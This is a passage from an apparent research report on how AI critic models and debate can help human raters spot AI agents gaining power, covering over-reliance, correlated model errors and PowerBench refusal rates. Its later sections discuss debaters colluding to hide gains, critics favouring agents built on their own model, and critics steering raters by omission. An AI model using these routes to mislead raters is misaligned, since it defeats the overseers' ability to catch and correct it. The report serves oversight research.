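Brown-Cohen and colleagues support the method with a mathematical proof about idealised debaters. They assume that neither the prover nor the estimator can tell the false claim from the true ones. In a real dispute about a finance department, the prover might be able to identify the false claim, and human raters would have to make sense of many probabilities at once. The method deals with claims that are too hard to work out. It doesn't supply evidence about next year, so both sides' probabilities for future events may still be guesses.

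### Gains that neither debater mentions

A debater has a reason to mention a gain only if doing so would help it win. In a debate about the approval summaries, neither model has a reason to bring up the finance account that never expires. The developer could instead ask a wider question, such as which power gain in the record is the largest. The debate would then work like the one about holidays. If the first model named the account and the second named a gain the rater considered larger, the second would win, so leaving out the largest gain would be risky.

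Having two models argue works only if raters recognise the larger gain when they hear about it. Suppose one model points out that a company can no longer run its payroll without the AI system, and the other points to a copied password. A rater who thinks of power as access might judge the password to be the larger gain every time, and training would then teach both models to stop mentioning dependence.

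Both models may also miss the gain. Using two copies of one model keeps the debaters equally skilled, but copies are likely to miss the same things. Two different models might find more between them, although the more skilled one could then win with weaker arguments.

A debater could also deliberately stay silent about the gain. Irving and colleagues insist that debate be zero-sum, because a shared reward for seeming honest could lead the models to agree on the same lie. This removes the reward for collusion inside the game, but it might not be enough if both models cared more about something outside it, such as keeping an account that either could use later. None of the debate experiments described here tested for this kind of collusion.

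### When a debate is worth its cost

Debates take time to read. Khan and colleagues' human judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, or roughly nine minutes each, though no transcript was longer than 900 words. At that rate, a rater would need about 150 hours to judge 1,000 flagged steps, not counting time spent checking logs.

A single critique may provide most of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed every round after the opening statements, the judges' scores barely changed. In the pairings where debate had helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rounds in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Khan and colleagues' human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds. Later rounds might still help train debaters, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

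For most flagged steps, one critique with its evidence is better than a debate, as long as the critic can also report that it found no gain. A debate makes more sense when the agent's defenders have a serious reply, a wrong label would do significant harm, and the two sides are likely to reach a fact that the rater can check. The dispute over the folder meets the last condition. Since a dispute over next year's habits doesn't, the rater would do better to record it as unresolved than to read six more rounds.

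## Showing the help without making raters defer to it

A critic model that is usually right can still make labels worse if raters stop checking what it writes. How often that happens depends partly on what raters see and when they see it. Whoever designs the rater's screen has four choices to make:

- whether the help appears before or after the rater's own judgement
- whether it contains evidence alone or also a verdict
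- whether it states how confident the assistant is
- whether it argues for one side or both

Suppose the assistant wrongly clears the expense agent's finance account on the grounds that scripts need accounts. A rater who would have noticed the missing expiry date without help, but now passes the account, has over-relied on the assistant. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which a rater rejects correct help.

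Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give that evidence more weight. Suppose the assistant has called the approval summaries harmless. The rater checks, finds that managers can still open every report, and becomes surer that the assistant is right. The rater then stops looking and misses the approval log, which shows that managers have almost stopped opening reports. Telling raters to check the assistant's work may not be enough, since this rater did some checking and still relied on the assistant too much.

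### Evidence with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, gives the most detailed comparison of displays. Raters recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's chatbot were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as the truth. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by splitting each one into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. It was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters and 80.6 percent for their majority vote.

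The researchers first combined the two sets of ratings without showing people any help. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how many of the valid runs agreed. Where confidence was above 0.62 they used the model's verdict, and elsewhere they used the raters' majority vote. That left only 280 sentences to the raters, who got 71.3 percent of them right, while the model got 60.5 percent. The gain over the model alone, in percentage points, was therefore

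$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5)\approx 1.6,$$

which raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. The method works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people do better than the model where its confidence is low. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the gain look a little larger than it would be on new ones.

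Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of help on the sentences where the model was unsure. Each form had its own group of about 70 raters, and another group worked unaided. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the ten groups.

| Help shown | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
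| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other two figures) | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did best when the model was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Adding the model's confidence didn't prevent this, and raters also over-relied on the model when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, but the drop could be due to chance. Evidence without reasoning or verdicts was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

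Showing raters a list of search results with no selected quotations made little difference either way, as did showing them a pair of arguments for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. Raters who saw the arguments were right 64.9 percent of the time. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

Raters relied too much on the help despite warnings and a bonus. Every screen with help warned raters that the help could mislead them. In a separate test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to raters who got at least 80 percent right, but this did not reduce over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts.

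Verdicts might still be worth showing if the assistant were right more often. Let $p$ be the share of cases it gets right, and suppose the accuracies in the table stayed the same whatever $p$ was. Raters who saw verdicts would be right in $0.86p+0.45(1-p)$ of cases, and raters who saw only evidence in $0.793p+0.64(1-p)$. Raters are more accurate with verdicts once $p$ is above about 0.74. But once $p$ is above about 0.76, the assistant alone is more accurate than raters who see its verdicts, and the developer would get better labels by using those verdicts directly. This calculation is rough because raters would probably do better on easier cases. Still, it suggests that showing verdicts improves on showing only evidence mainly when raters add little to the assistant's own accuracy.

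Evidence also helped less once raters had practice. In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, raters who saw evidence raised the combined accuracy of people and model to 91.3 percent, but people who had taken part before could join that group. In a later wave, combined accuracy was 90.3 percent when experienced raters had no help and only 90.5 percent when they saw evidence. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from practice. For these experienced raters, the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent.

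### Answering first, then seeing the model's answer

Jain and colleagues showed raters the help from the start. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people for their own answer first.

In Study 1, each of the 192 participants answered one two-choice question on each of four subjects: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for their answer, talked to an older OpenAI model, and gave a new probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered three of each person's four correctly. Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by copying its direct answers.

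People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, although less than when it was right. With the average shift, someone who started at 50 percent would have ended up about 82 percent sure of a right answer and 69 percent sure of a wrong one. Writing down their own answer first didn't prevent this. It may have made the shift smaller, but every participant wrote an answer first, so the study can't show by how much.

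Half of the participants also read a model-written argument for each answer before the conversation. They scored 73 percent and the rest scored 69 percent, but the analysis found no reliable overall benefit. When the model's direct answer was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments did clearly better. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so someone should repeat it. If the result holds up, it matters for power gains, because an assistant that wrongly clears a gain has also given a wrong direct answer.

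Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Raters could question a critic model in the same way, but they would find it much harder to catch a critic that was wrong but consistent.

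Study 2 gave people more time and internet access. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They gave one probability at the start, another after reading GPT-4's answer, and a third after their research. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time. The half of the freelancers who also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4, scored 73 percent, and the others scored 74 percent. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the lists' suggestions were likely to help.

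After doing research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same was true of a later group paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people became surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. A rater could easily do the same with a critique of the approval summaries. The rater might confirm that the agent stopped attaching reports and that a summary left out a hotel bill, then conclude that the agent has gained influence, without checking whether managers see such bills elsewhere.

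Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but some of the questions may have misled anyone who researched them. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help also averaged 73 percent, although two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers in the main study. No group researched the questions first and saw GPT-4's answer afterwards, which would have tested most directly whether the order matters.

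These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people talking to a model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and found that, on its factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. For example, someone who knows 20 percent of the answers and copies a model that is right on 75 percent of the others would score $0.2+0.8\times0.75$, or 80 percent, without checking anything the model said.

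That advantage disappears once the model has all of the person's knowledge. The explanation also doesn't cover the half of Bowman and colleagues' experiment that used questions about long texts. But it gives a reason to choose raters with knowledge the assistant lacks, such as how long finance accounts normally last at the company.

### Showing the two likeliest answers

Jain later directed a test of whether the fact-checking results carried over to other work. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items from nine sources to test knowledge, fact-finding, reading of long texts and detection of deception. They left one source out of the main analysis because the model, GPT-5-mini, answered nearly all of its items correctly. On the remaining test items, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority vote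 of unaided raters was right 49.9 percent of the time.

Combining the model's answers with the raters' by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. There was little to gain, because the model was wrong and the raters right on only 8.9 percent of items. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which items those were. On the three deception datasets, which are the closest to judging an agent's conduct, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer should check that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy on that kind of case before putting "90 percent confident" beside a flagged power gain.

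Xu and colleagues tested two forms of help on the items where the model was least confident. In one, raters saw the model's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 such items set aside for testing, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's own 37.7. Most of the gain came on items the model got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which could be chance.

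Raters adopted one of the model's suggestions in 61 percent of the cases where the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it seems milder than what happened in the fact-checking study, because these raters did no worse than unaided ones. Showing two likely answers also differs from showing two sides of an argument, since both answers can be wrong. Raters tended to favour the answer listed first, even when the second was right, so a screen that shows both sides should vary which comes first.

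The other form of help, splitting each item into subtasks, failed on all 17 deception items, and individual accuracy overall was only 26.3 percent. In one deception item, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model split the case into ten questions about gardening.

The two suggested answers worked better for deception. In six cases, most unaided raters were wrong and most aided raters were right, and the AI system had misbehaved in all six. The suggestion seems to have made people look more closely at conduct that others had dismissed. Six cases prove very little, but a developer would want a flag on the approval summaries to have this effect.

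### An order for showing the help

These results favour showing evidence early and verdicts late. For a step that may contain a power gain, the screen could work like this:

1. The rater reads the record around the step and writes down the probability that it contains a power gain, naming the gain if they see one.
2. The screen shows the steps that the assistant quoted and other evidence, such as log entries and permissions, but no explanation, verdict or confidence score.
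3. The rater gives a revised probability and a reason that cites a particular step or fact.
4. Only then does the screen show the assistant's explanation and verdict. The rater can respond, but the judgement from step 3 stays on file.

Suppose a rater first estimates a 20 percent chance that the approval summaries contain a power gain. The screen then shows the agent's instruction not to attach reports, a log in which managers go from opening 46 of 50 reports to opening 4 of 50, and one report beside its summary. The rater raises the estimate to 70 percent and writes that managers no longer see what they are approving. The rater then sees the critique, which points out that the finance system might alert managers to large charges. The rater hadn't thought of that and can now ask whether it does.

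Each step has some indirect support, not all of it strong. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Recchia and colleagues' experiments show that this isn't enough by itself, but the first judgement still shows the developer what the rater would have noticed alone. The fact-checking study supports showing evidence without a verdict. A review by Bertrand and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues mention, lists delaying the verdict among its remedies for confirmation bias. Asking raters for a reason is mostly common sense, since it should make it harder for them to change a label just because the assistant seems to suggest a different one.

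The developer should train on the judgement from step 3. If a rater changes their mind only after seeing the verdict, they may have been persuaded by a good argument or may have deferred to the verdict, and the label alone won't show which. A second rater who hasn't seen the verdict could judge the same case.

Even if the assistant gives no verdict, a rater who sees three quoted steps can guess that it found them suspicious. Recchia and colleagues warn that people who know or can guess a model's answer may be biased before any oversight method begins. The developer could reduce this bias by sometimes showing ordinary steps in the same format, with their own logs and permissions. Raters would then have to decide whether anything was wrong, though they would spend some time on harmless steps.

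Evidence may also help raters less with power gains than it did with facts. A quotation about the vitamin C in strawberries nearly settles whether a sentence about strawberries is accurate. But if an agent never returned its administrator rights, the rater may need an explanation to see how the quoted step and the final list of permissions fit together. The screen could add a neutral question, such as whether the agent still holds those rights. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, though, lists of things to look up didn't help, so a developer should test such questions before relying on them.

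Recording a judgement first could also make raters stubborn. Xu and colleagues found cases in which people seemed to form a strong opinion on first reading a long text and then rejected a correct suggestion. Raters might change their minds more easily if they were asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, although participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies gave probabilities and moved too readily towards wrong answers.

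The procedure is also slow. Every form of help in the fact-checking study slowed raters down, and evidence was among the slower forms. If the procedure added five minutes to each flagged step, 1,000 of them would take another 83 hours. For a small and obvious gain, such as a copied password, a quotation and a single judgement are probably enough.

Nobody has tested this order on power gains. If the rater has to judge whether managers will still rely on the summaries next year, step 2 can show them little. Their revised judgement may then be little more than a guess, and the explanation in step 4 will be harder to resist because they have nothing to check it against.

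## Checking whether the assistant misses what the raters miss

A screen can only show raters what the assistant has found, however well it presents the evidence. If the assistant overlooks the expense agent's approval summaries, a rater who would have missed them without help will probably still miss them. A shared blind spot is a kind of power gain that both raters and the assistant tend to miss. The assistant helps most when it misses different things than the raters do, so a developer needs to know how much their misses overlap.

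### How many gains both miss

Suppose raters working alone miss 60 percent of power gains and the assistant misses 40 percent. Suppose also that raters accept every real gain the assistant points out. A gain then escapes only if both miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{assistant misses})\times P(\text{rater misses}\mid\text{assistant misses}).$$

The first factor is 0.4, so the result depends on how often raters miss the gains that the assistant has missed.

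| Situation | Raters' misses among gains the assistant missed | Gains that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 60% | 24% |
| Errors are independent, but raters search less where they see no flag | 80% | 32% |
| Errors overlap fully | 100% | 40% |

Even if the assistant's misses fully overlap with the raters', fewer gains go unnoticed than the 60 percent that unaided raters miss. A weaker assistant whose errors differ from the raters' could do better still. If it missed 60 percent of gains independently of the raters, and the raters searched as hard as before, only 36 percent would go unnoticed.

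The 80 percent is an assumption, but there is some reason to expect raters to search less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. When they missed a defect, they were often highly confident, and some made only generic checks. They had no flagging model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a lack of flags would have reassured them.

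Raters also reject some correct flags. If they rejected one in ten, another 6 percent of all gains would go undetected ($0.6\times0.1$), raising the undetected share from 32 to 38 percent.

Errors can overlap even when the assistant and the raters have nothing in common, because some gains are harder for anyone to see. Suppose half the gains are direct and half indirect. Raters miss 30 percent of the direct gains and 90 percent of the indirect ones, while the assistant misses 10 percent and 70 percent. Overall, raters still miss 60 percent and the assistant 40 percent. If errors are independent within each kind, both miss 3 percent of direct gains and 63 percent of indirect ones. That is 33 percent of all gains, compared with 24 percent if errors were independent overall. This is another reason to report figures separately for each kind of gain.

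### Why an assistant may share its raters' blind spots

A language model learns about power mostly from what people have written, and they have probably written far more about stolen passwords than about managers who stop opening expense reports. Training on raters' labels can then reinforce this imbalance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that if people's supervision of AI research agents has a systematic flaw, agents trained on it will make errors that later human review is unlikely to catch.

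The same paper also expects AI systems to make errors unlike human ones, which it considers dangerous because reviewers may not recognise them. The difference could be an advantage in finding hidden gains of power, because raters might catch what the assistant misses, such as something about office life that any rater with a manager would notice.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model may not fill the gaps, because models resemble one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this similarity with a score called CAPA. Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA corrects for chance agreement, but it uses the probabilities that models give each answer and defines chance agreement as that of two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. Suppose two models answer four-option questions with full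 certainty, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If they were independent, both would be right on 49 percent of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on 3 percent ($0.3\times0.3\times\tfrac13$), so chance agreement is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76 percent, CAPA is $(0.76-0.52)/(1-0.52)$, or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41 percent. A critic that resembles the agent it reviews could be too lenient for the same reason. If the critic would also have created the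 finance account without an expiry date, it may not flag the missing date as a problem.

The second experiment trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models in a pair had made different mistakes. This suggests that a less capable model can help a stronger one improve if it has different knowledge.

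Finally, the researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this. If the trend continues, people will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to find, while the overseeing models become more likely to share them.

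All of this evidence comes from models available by early 2025. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they say their results show correlation, not causation. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models again had more errors in common, even across companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between them.

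Later work extends this to forecasts, which matter for long-term gains of power. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Surprising events cause some correlation by making everyone wrong at once, but they affect human forecasters too. Three models that all expect managers to go back to reading full reports may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

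These studies compare models with each other, but the joint-miss calculation requires a comparison between models and raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) makes one, though not about power. Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Llama labelled the topics of 200 quotations from community conversations. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (average F1 of 0.62) better than they matched the crowd's (0.44). This is weak evidence that one assistant might catch some of what raters miss, and that a second might add little to the first. But two labellers can disagree about what a text contains and still miss the same things.

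### PowerBench and the requests that models refuse

PowerBench, an October 2026 test of which requests models refuse, provides the most direct evidence on how models treat different kinds of power. Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with gaining power, removing someone else's power, or taking that power for the user. None of these requests named a method. They added 192 control requests that shift no power but that a cautious assistant might decline, such as explaining how a scam works. Another model judged each reply and counted it as a refusal if it gave no significant help.

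The researchers also rewrote the requests so that the user was an AI agent. They left requests about health out of this comparison because an agent has no health. As a result, its rates for human users differ slightly from the overall rates.

| Request | All requests, human user | Without health, human user | Without health, AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain power that nobody loses | 3.1% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
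| Remove another's power | 14.5% | 13.6% | 19.9% |
| Take another's power | 23.6% | 21.8% | 29.7% |
| Control | 20.3% | 20.3% | 23.3% |

Excluding the control, all 24 models refused most often when asked to help take power and least often when asked to help gain it without a loser. The refusal rate for taking power exceeded the sum of the other two power rates by 6.0 percentage points on average. Something about taking power, beyond the gain and the loss considered separately, seems to make the models refuse more often.

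Models refused more often when the affected party was larger. They refused 13.8 percent of requests to take power from one person and 41.3 percent of requests to take it from a whole society. Refusals to help remove power also rose with the size of the affected party, but the researchers found no clear trend for requests to gain power without taking it from anyone or for the control requests.

To test the effect of nationality, the researchers swapped the countries of the user and the affected party and kept the rest of each request the same. Models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. When nobody lost power, they favoured American users. American and Chinese models showed the same pattern. There was no overall bias for or against China, although models were more reluctant to help it take power from its allies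 or from neutral countries. The differences were small, with refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differing by at most 1.7 points.

An AI agent was refused more often than a person for every kind of request. The difference was largest for requests to take power from an individual, which were refused 11.9 percent of the time for a person and 22.3 percent for an AI agent. For requests to take power from a society, the rates were 38.7 and 45.2 percent.

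If critics judge power in the same way, they will notice gains with an obvious victim and judge the rest more leniently. The finance account takes almost nothing from anyone, so it resembles the requests that models hardly ever refused. Raters may well pass it for the same reason. Among requests to take power, models also refused those about attention less often than average, though this result was barely significant. Attention is close to influence, so a critic might also underrate the influence gained through the approval summaries.

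But refusal is weak evidence about what a critic would notice. Every self-empowerment request describes a gain of power, and the models helped with nearly all of them, presumably because most such gains are legitimate. So a model may recognise a gain and still help. Martorell and colleagues also excluded gains that need a step beyond the request, which leaves out most of the indirect gains that raters find hard to spot. The models answered with their reasoning switched off, and in a preliminary check on eight of them, reasoning made them refuse less.

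### Whose idea of power the labels teach

The best argument for assistance is that an assistant can help by looking where people don't, even if it understands power no better than they do. It can read all 400 steps of a record and give the last as much attention as the first. It has probably also seen documentation for more software than any rater has. Raters miss many gains of power because they lack knowledge that an assistant can easily supply, such as how long finance accounts normally last. People also have no single idea of power to protect, as the disagreements among Atif's film annotators showed.

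The argument against giving raters this help is that their labels may teach a later model the assistant's idea of power instead of people's. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, when crowdworkers labelled quotations alone, their majority labels included about 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other crowdworkers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81 and 87 percent. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People failed simple comprehension checks about as often with help as without it, so inattention doesn't seem to explain the shift.

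The content of the labels also changed. Crowdworkers found four quotations in which someone based a vaccination decision on data when they worked alone, and 19 when they had GPT-4's suggestions. The unaided workers may have overlooked 15, or GPT-4 may have applied a looser definition. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the only standard for comparison was the labels people gave without help.

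GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who saw its suggestions, although GPT-4's answers were the same. A developer could easily mistake the higher score for progress. Agreement among raters is no safeguard either, because suggestions can raise it. In the baseline, all five annotators agreed on 8 percent of GPT-4's suggested labels, compared with 38 percent when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. If an assistant treated power as a matter of access, its raters might come to agree that approval summaries are harmless, and their high kappa would look like evidence that they had been trained well.

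These participants were crowdworkers who saw suggestions from older models, with no evidence to check. Experts might resist such suggestions more. The size of the risk also depends on the question. It hardly matters whose idea of power led a rater to check whether the finance account has an expiry date, because the answer is a fact. But deciding whether the task needs the approval summaries takes judgement, and an assistant's view could replace the rater's without anyone noticing. It therefore makes sense to let raters use the assistant freely for the factual questions on their form and to collect more unaided answers to the others.

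### Swapping who gains

PowerBench suggests a test that a developer could run on its own critic. In the expense example, the developer would write two versions of the record that differ only in whose agent writes the approval summaries, such as the company's own in one and an outside contractor's in the other. If the critic objects only to the contractor's agent, its judgement depends on who gains power.

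With many such pairs, the developer can use the measure of bias that Martorell and colleagues used:

$$\text{direction}=\frac{b-c}{b+c}.$$

$b$ is the number of pairs in which the critic objects only to the contractor's agent, and $c$ is the number in which it objects only to the company's. Suppose the critic's verdict changes in 30 of 200 pairs, 21 times against the contractor and nine times against the company. The score is $12/30$, or 0.4. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4 percent of the time. With only four changes, a split of three to one gives a score of 0.5 but is very weak evidence of a bias.

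The developer also needs a comparison in which the swap shouldn't matter, because a critic may change its verdict between runs by chance. Martorell and colleagues swapped two neutral countries for this purpose and found no bias beyond chance.

Some swaps change the right answer. For example, a finance director may have the authority to decide what managers see, while an agent doesn't. So before running the critic, someone should write down whether each swap ought to change the answer. It seems especially worth trying a swap between an agent built on the same model as the critic and one built on a different model, because judges favour models like themselves.

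A critic that never notices approval summaries would get a perfect score on this test, because its verdict would never change. The test detects partiality, so it can reveal a blind spot shared with the raters only if that blind spot depends on who gains. To look for such a blind spot, the developer can give the same pairs to unaided raters. If they and the critic are both more lenient towards the company's own agent, a second opinion from the critic won't correct the raters' leniency.

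### Critics from different developers

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a simple model to show why different reviewers could catch more faults than extra copies of one. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults independently, only 1 percent will get past both. But if copies of one model always miss the same 2 percent, even 100 copies together will miss at least that much. The paper also warns that removing shared components doesn't guarantee independence, since unrelated reviewers can still miss the same hard cases.

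Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7 percent. But that wasn't significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, found, so the gain may have come more from the outside model's skill as a reviewer than from combining different models. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model. Song also couldn't confirm that the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

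Other results are less favourable. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities and found that errors were about as similar between models from different families as between models from the same family. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, reviewed pairs of correct and incorrect code from all ten. The lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95 percent of the incorrect versions, while the strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Each reviewer accepted the correct version and rejected the incorrect one in only 4 to 19 percent of pairs, so using a reviewer from a different developer would have helped little.

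How the developer combines the critics also matters. When Martorell and colleagues checked their judge, a majority of annotators had marked six of 60 replies as harmful. The judge marked none, though it still agreed with the annotators on 90 percent of the replies. Another candidate judge, GPT-5.4-nano, did better, with a kappa of 0.47, but a majority vote of three judges that included it had a kappa of zero. Six replies are too few to say much about these models, but in any majority vote, if only one critic flags a gain, the others will outvote it.

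For gains of power that people often miss, the developer should therefore show raters every flag, even if only one critic raises it. Raters will then see more false alarms. Two critics that each had the false-alarm rate of *SysAdmin*'s judge could together produce up to twice as many as that judge alone.

### Raters who work without help

A developer can also give a random tenth of the records to raters who don't see the assistant's critiques of them. Any gain of power these raters find that the assistant missed is direct evidence of a gap in its coverage. Their labels also provide a standard that the assistant hasn't influenced. Ideally, these raters have never used the assistant, because experienced users may have picked up its habits.

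If the raters' and the assistant's errors are independent, their two lists of gains can be used to estimate how many gains exist, as ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals twice. If raters find $R$ gains, the assistant finds $A$, and $B$ appear on both lists, the estimate is $RA/B$. Suppose there are 100 gains, of which unaided raters find 40 and the assistant finds 60. With independent errors, 24 gains appear on both lists, and the estimate is $40\times60/24=100$.

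If their errors overlap fully, the assistant finds everything the raters find, so 40 gains appear on both lists. The estimate is then $40\times60/40=60$. The developer would conclude that the assistant had found every gain, when it had missed 40. Close agreement between the lists can mean that little remains to find or that the assistant and the raters miss the same gains. To tell which, the developer needs some cases whose answers it already knows.

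Choosing unaided raters with different backgrounds may also help. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. When the researchers paired criticisms by two different AI models, 20.9 percent of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3.4 percent of pairs by two different people. Some of the models' shared points may simply have been correct, and the figures don't show what both models missed. But they suggest that another person may raise more new concerns than another model would. For the expense agent, someone who has had to close a departed employee's old accounts might notice the missing expiry date.

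## Limiting an assistant's power to steer the raters

A critic makes an honest error if it fails to flag the expense agent's approval summaries because it can't know that managers have stopped opening reports. It is steering the raters if its training or aims give it something to gain from a "harmless" label and its advice leans that way. For example, the critic may favour the agent because both run on the same model, or training may have rewarded the critic whenever raters accepted its critiques. The critic can steer without intending to. If critiques of approval summaries lost reward because raters rejected them, training will have made such critiques rarer.

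One critique seldom shows whether the critic made an honest error or steered the rater, but a pattern over many cases might. Honest errors mostly depend on how hard a gain is to see, while steering depends on what the critic's training rewarded. If a critic misses never-expiring accounts three times as often when they belong to agents built on its own model, difficulty is a poor explanation. The two problems also need different remedies, because giving the critic more information fixes many honest errors but would only help a critic that steers raters do so more effectively.

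### Advice as a gain of power

A critic influences a rater in roughly the way the approval summaries influence a manager, by selecting what the person knows when they decide. The five questions that raters ask about an agent therefore also apply to the critic.

The assistant gains influence over labels, and so does whoever controls it. This disadvantages the raters, whose own judgement counts for less, and anyone who relies on the labels. Some of this influence is necessary, since advice that never changed a label would be useless. But the assistant probably doesn't also need to choose which records raters see, rank the flags and draft the raters' reasons. The influence can also last, because the labels may be used to train later models.

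### Why omissions are hard to notice

An assistant can steer raters by leaving a gain out of its critique, stressing trivial gains, or calling an excessive gain necessary. If the critique says the finance account was necessary, raters can check whether a more limited account would have been enough, but they can't do this if the critique never mentions the account.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why omissions are harder to catch than fabrications in legal documents drafted with AI. A made-up court case appears in the text, so a lawyer can look it up. If the draft leaves out a case that decides the matter, nothing in the text points to the gap, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Similarly, a rater would have to read all 400 steps of a record to find an omission, which the critic was supposed to make unnecessary.

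Models that review other models' work show a large gap of this kind. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models checked lists of acceptable answers after the researchers had either added two wrong entries or removed two right ones. In the weakest form of review, with one model and no extra information, the models caught 71 to 86 percent of the additions but only 10 to 15 percent of the removals. A stronger reviewer that could see every possible entry still did worse on removals than on additions, once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

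People may not have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found it in models that check clinical notes, but also cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same share as of the factual errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who used AI summaries of patients' charts reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts, so they noticed at least some of the gaps.

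But physicians know what a patient's chart should contain. Raters often know much less about the agent's workplace, so they will probably find omissions harder to notice.

### Persuading the public and advising a rater

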